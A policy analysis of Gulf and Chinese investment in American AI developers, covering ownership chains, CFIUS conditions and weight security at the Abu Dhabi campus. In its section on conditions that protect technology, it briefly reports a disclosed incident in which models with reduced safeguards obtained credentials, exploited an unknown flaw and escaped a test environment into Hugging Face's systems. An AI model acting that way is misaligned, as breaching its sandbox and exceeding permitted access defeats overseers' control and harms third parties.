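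Evidence about market access is thinner. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American firms at the time of the listing. A government may want such ties without getting special terms from a company it has invested in.

The argument that Anthropic stays silent about the UAE rests mainly on the policy paper that Biddle criticized for warning about authoritarian AI without mentioning Abu Dhabi. He also says the company seldom acknowledges the Emirati stake in public. Yet Anthropic named MGX in its funding announcement the same month, so it was not hiding its investor. A better test would compare what Anthropic published about the UAE before and after MGX invested, and compare that with what it publishes about similar governments that have no stake in the company. If Anthropic criticized surveillance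 in other monarchies but stopped mentioning the UAE, the omission would be harder to explain innocently.

### What the American suppliers show

Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google are better evidence that an investor without votes can matter. The two companies together own 28 percent of Anthropic, all in non-voting stock. According to Allocations, court disclosures reported in early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14 percent and had no voting control, board seat or board observer, so on paper it looked like a passive investor.

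But Anthropic also rents computing power from Google and Amazon and sells through their cloud services. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Sales through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic told investors these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that the companies may learn things that help their competing products.

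Some of this power appears in the financing contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Suppliers' contracts also govern what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

The comparison supports part of the critics' argument, because a company can depend on a shareholder that has no votes. It also suggests that the dependence comes from the contracts rather than the shares. If Google sold its stake, Anthropic would still owe it the $121.3 billion. Similarly, a developer that used data centers owned by a Gulf fund would still depend on the fund after it sold its shares.

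MGX could become that kind of supplier. With partners, it has bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expanding it. It is also developing a large computing campus in France with the French state bank Bpifrance and Mistral, which will have priority access. MGX also holds shares in SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The SpaceX shares give MGX little leverage, since Musk decides how SpaceX uses its computers. But an investigator who looked only at MGX's shares in Anthropic would miss all three connections.

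### How much the developers need Gulf money

The leverage that Amodei described depends on how hard an investor would be to replace in the next round. By November 2026, Anthropic could have replaced MGX easily. Bloomberg reported that investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. Investors often ask for more than they expect to get in a popular sale, so the figure exaggerates demand. But other buyers would surely have taken any shares MGX did not, so an allocation was a favor to the fund.

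The money also gives Anthropic time. It sold shares to the public and, privately at the same price, to seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf (Anthropic 2026). Zinner estimates that it will keep about $117 billion after fees. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculated it had before the offering, that makes nearly $250 billion, or three and a half times the $70.7 billion in obligations due within twelve months of September.

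The offering added somewhat less to Anthropic's resources than it appears to, because Google's $10 billion and AMD's $2.5 billion in the private sale counted toward financing they had already agreed to provide. Anthropic can therefore draw $12.5 billion less from them later. It also owes roughly $900 billion over the full length of its contracts, so it may well need outside capital again, perhaps in a downturn.

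Anthropic's listing still changes what a displeased shareholder can do. If MGX sells its shares, the buyer pays MGX and Anthropic loses no cash. A large sale might push down the price, which would hurt employees who own stock and make the next share issue more expensive, but that is a weaker threat than refusing to fund a private company whose bills are due. Anthropic can also sell new shares to thousands of investors at once instead of negotiating with a few.

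Now that Anthropic is public, it can no longer choose its shareholders, which is a drawback for anyone worried about foreign ownership. In 2024 it could keep Saudi buyers out of the FTX sale, but the Saudi sovereign wealth fund can now buy Class A shares on Nasdaq like anyone else. Those shares would carry only ordinary votes, which would make them less useful for putting pressure on the company. The purchase would normally be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if it brought no other access or influence.

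A listing also somewhat limits investors' private access to company information. Investors in private companies often have contractual rights to financial information, which usually end when the company goes public. American securities rules, which are meant to protect other investors rather than model weights, also restrict a listed company from giving important news to selected shareholders first. But the company may share such news with an investor that agrees to keep it confidential, and the rules may not cover a briefing on training methods if nothing in it would move the share price.

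OpenAI, by contrast, was still private when MGX's directors met in October, although Varghese reports that both it and Anthropic were preparing for possible listings. MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly and co-led its latest round, so the "soft power" argument is stronger there than at Anthropic. But MGX was one of several co-leads, and the round was so large that OpenAI needed many other investors too. To know how much MGX mattered, we would need to know how much it contributed and whether anyone else offered to take its place.

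MGX's stakes in three competing developers could increase or reduce its influence over them. The fund can credibly threaten to invest its next billion dollars in a rival. But it would also lose money if it damaged any of the three, and its $20 billion gain on Anthropic gives it a strong reason to avoid a scandal. Even without applying pressure, MGX could pass one company's methods to another, or to G42, its founding partner, if several of the developers gave it technical briefings.

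### What the Gulf states need from Washington

The Gulf governments depend on the United States for the most advanced AI chips, which they cannot easily buy elsewhere. G42 and Humain need American licenses to get them, and the Commerce Department authorized shipments to both in November 2025 on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The UAE's preliminary agreement to import 500,000 chips a year also depends on continued American approval. If an Emirati fund were caught demanding model weights from Anthropic, Washington could stop the shipments.

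Losing chip licenses is a much larger threat than a forced sale of shares. Suppose that a favor from a developer would be worth $1 billion to a Gulf government, and that American officials have a 5 percent chance of discovering the pressure and cancelling chip licenses worth $50 billion. The expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the government should not ask. If the chance of discovery is only 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $500 million and asking becomes worthwhile. Chip licenses therefore work well as a deterrent to crude demands that someone might report, but do little about an executive's private guess at what an investor would like.

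Deterrence also requires American officials who are willing to act. The half-billion-dollar investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company that Senate Democrats described could make punishment less likely, even if nobody promised anything in return. Officials may also want what the investor wants. The Trump administration has supported data centers in the Gulf, so officials would have little reason to object if a developer built one there to please MGX.

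On the present evidence, Gulf funds probably have little power over Anthropic, and less since its listing. Their power over OpenAI is harder to judge. At SpaceX, it depends mainly on Musk's own interests, and we can learn almost nothing about those from the share structure. The data centers are the most likely place to find influence, because it is difficult to separate the commercial reasons for building in the Gulf from the wish to please an investor there.

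### What disclosure would settle the question

Anthropic has shown that a developer can publish an investor's terms. It attached 33 exhibits to its registration statement, and Rijo draws on them for Google's revenue targets, a 12 percent cap connected with Amazon's stake and the interest rate on Broadcom's notes. Outsiders can also calculate from the prospectus that Amazon would own 23.6 percent if it converted all its notes. They need the same detail about state funds: the number and class of shares, any board or observer seat, rights to information, side letters, and contracts with companies that the same state owns.

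Ordinary securities rules will require investors to disclose only part of this. An investor generally has to identify itself when it owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares in a listed American company. MGX could hold tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic stock and stay below that level. Many large funds also report their listed American shares every quarter. Those reports would show how many shares a fund holds, but not a private letter or a dinner with the chief executive.

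To show that an investment influenced a company's decisions, an investigator would need records of how the company made them. For a data center, these would include the ranking of possible sites before the investor became involved, any message in which the fund or its government mentioned the site, and the reasons managers gave the board. The investment probably made no difference if Abu Dhabi was already the cheapest site, but a move from fifth to first in the ranking a week after a meeting about the next funding round would suggest influence.

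Requests that a company refused matter just as much. A developer could log every request from a state investor or its government, along with the answer and the reason, and let an independent body inspect the log. The trust could do this at Anthropic, and the Foundation could at OpenAI. If the log showed that the company had refused most requests and lost no funding, the leverage argument would be much weaker. A log with no requests would be weaker evidence, because executives may anticipate an investor's wishes.

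The log could partly address that problem if executives also had to record when they considered an investor's likely reaction to a decision. Some executives would leave this out, but a regulator with the power to demand emails and drafts from the time could compare them with the log, and those records would be hard to rewrite later. CFIUS has that power but may never have grounds to use it for a stake that carries no special rights.

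## Chinese capital and the problem of hidden investors

Unlike Gulf funds, Chinese investors rarely invest openly in American AI developers, partly because of US policy and partly because the largest developers turn them away. But a developer can refuse Chinese money only if it knows where the money comes from, and private shares often reach their final owners through several funds and offshore companies.

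### Why few Chinese investors buy openly

In the previous decade, Chinese venture firms, family offices and wealthy individuals backed many Silicon Valley start-ups, often through offshore vehicles that obscured the source of the capital, according to The Edge Singapore. Palazzolo's *AI Startups Raising Money From China Are Taking a Risk* reports that leading Chinese venture firms were quietly buying minority stakes in smaller AI companies even after Washington began restricting China's access to American technology.

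Congress extended CFIUS's reach to some minority stakes in 2018, largely in response to Chinese investment. The America First Investment Policy of 2025 took a tougher tone. Neither measure bans a Chinese investor from buying a few passive shares, but both make such a shareholder awkward for a company that sells to the US government or expects CFIUS to review its next funding round.

OpenAI has barred Chinese investors from its private rounds, according to an unnamed source in The New York Times' *Absent From the SpaceX and OpenAI I.P.O.s?* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, excluded investors in mainland China and Hong Kong from its public offering in June 2026. The lead banks told other banks to refuse orders from customers there, including private banking clients, according to The Standard's *SpaceX IPO bars investors from China and Hong Kong Bloomberg News reports*. The US government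 is SpaceX's biggest customer and provided about $4 billion of its revenue in 2025, so the company had a commercial reason to keep Chinese investors out. Aaron Bartnick, who oversaw CFIUS policy in the Biden White House, told the Times that these restrictions appeared to be voluntary. A month before SpaceX's offering, Chinese investors could take part in Cerebras's.

Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic closed its IPO to institutional investors from mainland China and Hong Kong. Several banks cited ITAR, but those American rules mainly cover exports of weapons and military know-how, so the banks were probably being cautious. The exclusion did Anthropic little harm, and the excluded investors may still be able to buy its shares on the stock market.

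Anthropic has also published a rule about Chinese ownership, but it applies to customers, not shareholders. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any customer that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or other places where Anthropic does not offer its products. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operated, and that they might use its models to train their own. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls the restriction a first for an American AI company.

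The announcement does not explain how to count indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singaporean holding company that owns 60 percent of a customer, multiplying the two figures gives 36 percent, which is below the limit. Counting the holding company as fully Chinese gives 60 percent. Anthropic could refuse the customer either way, because the rule also covers companies whose ownership subjects them to Chinese control. A similar rule for shareholders would achieve little, because an investor can learn a great deal from a developer while owning far less than half of it.

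### How an investor disappears from view

A private company often has some control over who buys its shares, but its register lists only the direct holders. If a venture fund invests, the register lists the fund, while the fund's manager keeps the names of the limited partners who supplied the money.

Many investors also use special-purpose vehicles, funds that pool money to buy shares in a single company. In 2024 the venture firm Menlo set up a $750 million vehicle to invest in Anthropic, and Thrive Capital created a similar one for OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *How Investors Are Using SPVs to Buy Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mascarenhas) describes how such vehicles multiplied as demand for AI shares grew. The Information reports that brokers now resell private shares through several layers of vehicles, some so complex that it is unclear what the investors own.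 Many private companies forbid trading their shares without approval, but selling an interest in a vehicle does not change the registered shareholder, so the company may not notice the sale.

In their letter to the Defense Department, Senators Warren and Kim describe Chinese investors who add another layer of ownership by setting up companies in the British Virgin Islands or the Cayman Islands. These companies then invest in American funds run by Western managers, and the Chinese investors do not appear in public records.

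Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 80 percent of a Cayman company. The Cayman company supplies 40 percent of the money in an American special-purpose vehicle, and the vehicle owns 2 percent of a developer worth $200 billion. The Shanghai company's economic share of the developer is:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0064, or 0.64 percent

That share is worth $1.28 billion. The table shows what each party could see if nobody filed with CFIUS.

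| Link in the chain | Developer | Fund manager | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle owns 2 percent of the developer | Yes, on its share register | Yes | Perhaps, from press reports or databases |
| The Cayman company supplied 40 percent of the vehicle's money | Only if the manager reveals it | Yes, in its own files | Usually only by asking the manager |
| The Shanghai company owns 80 percent of the Cayman company | Only if the manager knows and reveals it | Only if the Cayman company reveals it | Only from the manager, intelligence or another government |

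If the Shanghai company used five such chains, each with a different manager, it would have 3.2 percent of the developer, worth $6.4 billion. No single manager would know the total. Experts told ProPublica that federal officials regularly ask companies to add up their Chinese investments. This developer could not give them an accurate figure.

Even if CFIUS discovered the whole chain, it might have no power to act, because the exception for American-managed funds protects a passive limited partner that receives no covered technical information. Officials would have to find out who the investor was and what information it had received, and the evidence for both would be in private files.

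### SpaceX's Chinese shareholders

Most public information about Chinese money in SpaceX comes from a Delaware lawsuit between two investors. One of them, Iqbaljit Kahlon, runs Tomales Bay Capital, which bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them to others. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that, according to Kahlon's testimony, SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because it was a defense contractor, but found them "acceptable" if they invested through offshore vehicles.

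SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy, only "preferences that kind of feel like a policy". He said he asked fund managers to stay away from Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean owners. In the public part of his testimony, nobody asked him whether an offshore vehicle made Chinese money acceptable, so that claim rests mainly on Kahlon. Johnsen did say he trusted Kahlon to bring in only investors the company approved of.

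Of the 13 lawyers and other experts ProPublica consulted, 12 had never heard of an American company with such a requirement and could think of no purpose for it except to conceal Chinese ownership. SpaceX may have been hiding larger Chinese holdings from regulators, or it may only have wanted to keep lawful investments out of the news.

In 2021 Leo Group, a Shanghai company, sent Kahlon $50 million to invest in SpaceX. Kahlon had offered Leo quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with Johnsen, according to court records that ProPublica described in October 2025. Business updates would not count as technical information under CFIUS's rules, but a visit might provide some, depending on what the visitors saw. The investment became public through Leo's own regulatory filing rather than an American review. The Chinese press reported the filing, which named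 SpaceX, and SpaceX had the purchase canceled. Kahlon testified that he had been planning to tell Johnsen about Leo and expected him to agree.

Kahlon also testified that some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", meaning SpaceX's own list of shareholders. SpaceX would not need to trace offshore companies to find them.

In June 2026 the court unsealed a list of investors in Kahlon's funds. ProPublica found at least a dozen with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, who had invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. Other entries were shell companies whose owners ProPublica could not identify. A lawyer for Tomales Bay replied that the investors were passive, had received only financial reports about their funds, and were nearly all citizens of countries that are not American adversaries. Kahlon's offer to Leo shows he was willing to promise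 more than financial reports, but it is weak evidence that other investors received more, since SpaceX stopped that deal.

As of March 2025, the Chinese investments in SpaceX with a public dollar figure totaled well under $100 million. At the company's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, even $100 million would have bought only 0.3 percent of it. A stake that small would give investors little influence over Elon Musk, so the more realistic concern is what they learned. The true total may be much larger, because these investments came to light only through a lawsuit, press reports and ProPublica's efforts to unseal the records.

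When SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, any of these investors who still held their stakes became indirect owners of an AI developer without buying anything new. If they gained no additional rights, CFIUS probably had no new investment of theirs to review. A developer that had refused Chinese money could likewise acquire Chinese shareholders by merging with a company that had accepted it.

### The Gulf funds' ties to China

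An investor can be well known and still have ties that worry officials. The main example is MGX's founding partner G42, which had links to Huawei and has been accused of helping China improve its missiles.

G42 has since reportedly cut its ties to Huawei and made security commitments to the US government. Microsoft's investment in G42 and the Commerce Department's approval of chip shipments suggest that Microsoft and two administrations found those commitments good enough to proceed. These decisions are weaker evidence that G42 kept its commitments, because Microsoft and the Trump administration had other reasons to want the deals. Outsiders do not know what inspectors found at G42 or how thoroughly they looked.

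Some of these changes are easier to verify than others. An inspector can see whether a data center still contains Huawei equipment. Corporate records can show whether a company has sold its Chinese investments, though officials would also need to check that the buyer was not an affiliate. Verifying that engineers have stopped sharing know-how with former partners is much harder, and the missile allegation concerns a transfer of technology. Disclosing G42's shareholders would not have revealed any of this, because a company can work closely with Huawei without either owning shares in the other.

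A developer's secrets could reach China through MGX only if the fund obtained them, someone there passed them to G42 or another partner, and that partner passed them on to China. The allegations about G42 make only the last step more plausible. A developer can therefore largely avoid the risk by giving MGX no technical information, without having to decide whether G42 has changed.

### American capital in Chinese AI

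The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese technology because such investment often brings "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The program in force since January 2025 judges AI investments partly by what a system is for and how much computing its training used. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a stricter rule that would drop those tests and prohibit investment in AI systems altogether, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The rule would also cover a company outside China if a Chinese person could direct its management through shares, a contract or other means. Rhodium connects this change to Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents whose move to Singapore made it hard for the Treasury to justify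 reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark. Public comments are due by 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The new rule would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

China also disregarded Manus's move to Singapore when its main economic planning agency ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its purchase of the company. Meta had bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the order as part of an effort to keep Chinese AI talent and intellectual property out of American hands. Meta said the deal was lawful, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), but Manus announced in August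 that it would become independent again. It also told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. Tencent and two Chinese venture firms planned to buy Meta's stake for about what Meta had paid, according to ifeng's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) confirmed in September that the founders were running the company again. Meta could return the shares, but its staff may still know a good deal about Manus. China has since tried to stop such transfers earlier. Regulators have reportedly told AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to refuse American capital unless the government approves it, according to AllMind's summary of a Bloomberg report.

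### What naming the ultimate owners would settle

If developers had to identify the people and companies at the end of each ownership chain, officials could find out what share of SpaceX belongs to Chinese investors. They could also learn whether Chinese money is in the investment vehicles that hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and whether one investor is using several of them.

The disclosure threshold would matter a great deal. Suppose every vehicle had to name anyone who supplied at least 25 percent of its money. In the example above, the Shanghai company supplied 32 percent (0.80 × 0.40), so the manager would have to name it. If it invested the same sum through four Cayman companies, each would supply only 8 percent of the vehicle's money, and the manager would have to know that they belonged together to see that the threshold had been met. A dollar threshold would suit AI developers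 better. One percent of a $4 billion vehicle is $40 million, while 25 percent of a $5 million vehicle is $1.25 million.

The rule would also have to define who counts as a Chinese investor. One person on the Tomales Bay list co-founded a Beijing venture capital firm that had backed Chinese space companies. The firm says he is a Singaporean citizen who lives in Singapore and received no nonpublic information from SpaceX, but a 2024 profile reported that he had spent almost all of the previous 20 years in China. ProPublica found no evidence that he did anything improper. A rule based on citizenship would not cover him, but one based on where he works might. CFIUS could judge such cases better if it received each investor's citizenship, residence and source of funds.

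Developers could give CFIUS this information about their investors confidentially, since many investors have lawful reasons for privacy. The public would then have to trust the committee to use it. Disclosure would be most useful before a developer went public, because shares in a listed company change hands constantly. Managers of investment vehicles would also have to report sales of interests in them, or the information would soon be out of date.

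Sarah Bauerle Danzman, an academic who has examined foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question was whether investors in China had received nonpublic information about SpaceX's technology or strategy. A complete list of owners would not answer that question. Officials would need the fund managers' messages to their investors, SpaceX's visitor logs, and records of who attended its briefings.

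## Whether conditions on investors can protect weights and governance

Once officials know who an investor is and what it will receive, they can allow a deal on conditions. In its 2025 report, CFIUS lists the kinds of conditions it adopted that year, from separate computer networks to government-approved directors, without naming the companies that accepted them. Similar conditions could help considerably in keeping an investor's staff away from an AI developer's weights. They would offer much less protection against pressure on executives, and very little against theft by people who own no shares in the company.

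### The risk has to come from the deal

The law lets CFIUS impose conditions only to reduce a security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction". Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign state, and a fund's investment would raise that to 6 percent. CFIUS can address the extra percentage point, but it cannot use the investment to make the developer fix the weaknesses behind the other five. Even perfect conditions could therefore leave a 5 percent annual risk.

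The risk from an investor is hard to separate in practice from a company's general security weaknesses. A poorly guarded server is more dangerous when a shareholder's staff visit the building, and stronger access controls would also keep out thieves unconnected to the investor. But if the investor never visits and has no account on the company's systems, officials would struggle to show that its shareholding creates the need for those controls.

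CFIUS can bind only the parties to the deal. If MGX bought shares in OpenAI, both companies could make promises to CFIUS, but G42, MGX's founding partner, would not be a party. MGX could still promise to pass nothing on to G42.

### Conditions that protect the technology

CFIUS can bar a company from sharing technical information with an investor, or limit who may use certain systems. For an AI developer, these conditions would have to cover training methods and the results of failed experiments as well as weights. A monitor could check whether anyone from the investor has access to the weights, inspect logs of who copied large files, and read the slides from investor briefings. Conversations are harder to check, and an engineer can explain in two sentences why an expensive training run failed, which could save the listener months of work. Limits on what shareholders may see also would not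 stop the investor's government from becoming a paying customer and training its own model on the answers it receives.

A condition requiring separate networks prevents an investor from reaching weights through shared computer systems. It matters most after a takeover, when the buyer wants to merge the two companies' email and file storage. A fund that owns 3 percent of a developer normally has no connection to the developer's network, so the condition would change little unless the fund's affiliates also ran data centers for the developer.

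Inspectors could test the separation by trying to reach the protected systems from the investor's side. They should not rely on the company's word, because companies can be wrong about how isolated their systems are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI was running several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

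CFIUS can also require certain facilities and operations to stay in the United States, which keeps weights out of a foreign government's physical reach. A monitor would need an inventory of every copy of the weights, the developer's cloud contracts, and records of who holds the encryption keys to check compliance. A complete ban on foreign copies would stop the developer from running its models near foreign customers, and the parties might abandon the deal rather than accept it. A narrower condition could keep unreleased models and training code in the United States while allowing older models to run abroad. Either condition would fail if overseas staff could download the files or someone stole them over the internet.

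When monitors find a breach of any condition, they first work with the company to correct it, and CFIUS reports that many breaches lead to no penalty. That is reasonable for a late report or an untrained employee, but nobody can correct a breach once an investor has copied the weights.

### Conditions that protect governance

CFIUS can require a company to appoint a government-approved security officer, director or board observer. The officer could help prevent theft by recording the investor's visits and checking who has access to the weights, while the director would see decisions about customers and releases that the investor might try to influence. Officials would check compliance through annual reports, audits and interviews. The condition can fail because these appointees depend on colleagues for information. For example, a director who sees a plan for a data center in Abu Dhabi cannot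 tell from the board papers whether a manager chose the site to please an investor.

A voting trust or proxy agreement lets someone else cast the investor's votes, and a monitor can check compliance against the company's voting records. It has no effect on a fund that holds only non-voting shares. It also adds little at Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX, where a trust, a foundation or a founder can already outvote the investor or choose most of the board.

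Some governance conditions could weaken these companies' own protections. If CFIUS required an eighth director at Anthropic, the four that the trust elects would no longer be a majority. If the approved director instead took one of the trust's seats, the trust would choose only three of seven. A board observer without a vote would avoid this. At OpenAI, the Foundation could dismiss an approved director unless the agreement prevented it. At SpaceX, one director among nine could not stop Elon Musk, who controls the election of the others. An investor could also approach Musk through one of his other companies that had made no promises to CFIUS.

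Limits on communication come closest to dealing with informal pressure. CFIUS can restrict contact between the investor and the company, and require approval before foreign nationals visit. Monitors could check visitor logs, calendars and company email, which would help protect know-how. But the agreement would have to let the investor and the company discuss money, and the investor's greatest leverage comes from the next funding round. People can also talk on private phones or at conferences, and an executive can act on a guess about what the investor wants without any communication.

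CFIUS can require an investor to get approval before it increases its stake or rights. Otherwise, a fund that has already been reviewed can often buy more shares without another review. The condition would let officials limit a developer's growing dependence on one fund, and they could check compliance against the share register after each funding round. However, CFIUS can impose it only on a deal within its jurisdiction. The condition would also have to cover loans and data center contracts, which can increase dependence without changing the stake. Refusing approval in a downturn could hurt the developer if it had no other buyer for its shares.

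### Whether officials could steer a developer

Some conditions on CFIUS's list protect the US government as a customer. Companies have promised to keep supplying it for set periods, to consult it before certain business decisions, and to give it certain rights if they leave a line of business. These promises make sense when a foreign buyer takes over the only American maker of a military part, because the buyer could close the factory.

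At an AI developer, similar promises could give officials a say in whom the company serves and how customers may use its models. The Defense Department, which blacklisted Anthropic in the dispute over its usage limits, sits on CFIUS. If Anthropic had been waiting for CFIUS to clear a large investment at the time, officials could have hinted that relaxing those limits would make approval easier. There is no public evidence that officials have pressured a developer this way, but the committee's secrecy would make it hard to detect. The government did obtain lasting rights in U.S. Steel when it approved Nippon Steel's purchase of the company.

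CFIUS can impose conditions only for risks that come from the deal, which should prevent such bargaining. A fund with no votes cannot make Anthropic stop supplying the army, so the case for a supply condition is weakest for passive investors, the kind developers usually accept. A company that needs the money by a certain date may still find it easier to accept the condition than to contest it. Congress could make abuse harder by requiring CFIUS to record how each condition relates to the investor, and to end the condition when the investor sells.

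### Routes that do not depend on shares

The table shows how weights, know-how or influence might reach a foreign state, and where CFIUS could intervene.

| Route | What could pass | Can CFIUS reach it? | What could address it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investor's formal rights | Know-how, influence, possibly weights | Yes, if they bring control or make the stake a covered investment | Disclosure of the terms |
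| Informal contact | Know-how, influence | Mostly through conditions on a deal it can already review | Company records of requests and meetings |
| Commercial contracts | Weights, know-how, influence | Usually not, unless a condition on a reviewed deal covers them | Export licenses |
| Overseas data centers | Weights | Not the site itself, though a condition could keep some weights out | Export licenses, security standards |
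| Employees | Weights, know-how | Only if the deal adds to the risk | Staff screening, security standards |
| Theft by outsiders | Weights, know-how | Only if the deal makes theft easier | Security standards |

Contracts can also expose a developer's systems to people it has never dealt with. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the American law firm WilmerHale, warns that attackers may put surveillance software on cooling and building-management systems, and that suppliers, vendors' connections and customers all create risks. CFIUS can require a company to review such contracts before giving outsiders access to its systems, but again only as part of a deal that CFIUS has the power to review.

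A foreign state can also be both an investor and a customer. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, sovereign investors and energy companies in November 2026. Regional funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. CFIUS could examine an investment in that round if it carried the relevant rights, but the Abu Dhabi government's contract to use OpenAI's products would generally be outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

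### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a group of data centers with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 would build it and several American companies would help to operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first part is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the UAE president's website (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete by 8 December 2026 (Nagraj, *UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026).

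G42 probably owns the chips in the data center it is building for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which projects that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), so one senior Emirati official oversees both an OpenAI shareholder and the company building its data center. A promise by MGX to stay away from OpenAI's technology would give less protection if G42's technicians worked on the machines that held it.

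OpenAI will almost certainly keep the weights of some models at the site, since it plans to run models there. The campus is supposed to provide fast service to people within 3,200 kilometers, nearly half the world's population. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. This suggests that OpenAI's newest models may run there, though OpenAI could instead serve them from the United States with a slightly longer delay. If OpenAI trained models at the site, it would probably need to keep training code there too.

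The public security commitments mostly concern chips and customers. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion. The UAE and the United States reserved the computers for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and agreed to work on checking who uses them. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release, describes a compliance framework for the chips called the Regulated Technology Environment. One statement quoted in UAE Preferred's *US G42 strike AI chip deal in boost for UAE tech sector* also promises a "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, but outsiders would need to see the contracts to know what that requires.

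G42's existing data centers in the UAE give some idea of its security methods. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 uses only Western hardware, encrypts its computing systems and keeps them physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment. It screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. These measures should make it harder for a Chinese company to obtain chips or use them secretly. They would protect OpenAI less well against the Emirati state, because G42 runs them. G42 also monitors activity inside the buildings, partly to detect customers training very large models, which could reveal something about its tenants' work.

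To judge the risk to weights, we would need to know who holds the encryption keys, who repairs the machines, and whether G42's staff can enter the server rooms alone. Encryption protects stored files well, but the chips need the weights in usable form while a model runs. A state that controls the building could have years to look for a way to extract them.

Six people told Reuters that officials were revising plans for the campus after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. The later parts will probably be spread across the country, with some facilities underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. Spreading out the computers would protect them from missiles, but OpenAI could then have to guard copies of its weights in more places.

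The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. In November 2025, it approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Its export bureau, BIS, relaxed the controls in July 2026, and the Emirati government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer need licenses for advanced chips (Federal Register, 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). Certain American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need them either (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

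BIS can attach security terms to an individual license, so it has fewer chances to set them when a company needs no license. It still restricts dangerous uses and has an export control officer in the country. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must also become American companies by April 2027 or apply again, but changing where G42 is incorporated would not by itself change who controls it. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), who criticize the rule in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return.

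The July rule may also reduce the number of investments reported to CFIUS. According to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), approved Emirati organizations will have to make fewer mandatory filings when they invest in American companies. MGX is not one of the two approved Emirati companies, and the approval of government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies, so MGX probably gains no exemption from these filings. BIS promised only to look favorably on license applications involving MGX for exports of chips and servers to the UAE.

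BIS removed the general license requirement for model weights in November 2026, and CFIUS has no authority over the campus itself, because nobody is buying an American business there. Emirati authorities have physical power over the site. OpenAI's own precautions and contracts are therefore the main protection for its weights, unless the Commerce Department sends it a letter like those it sent to Anthropic in June.

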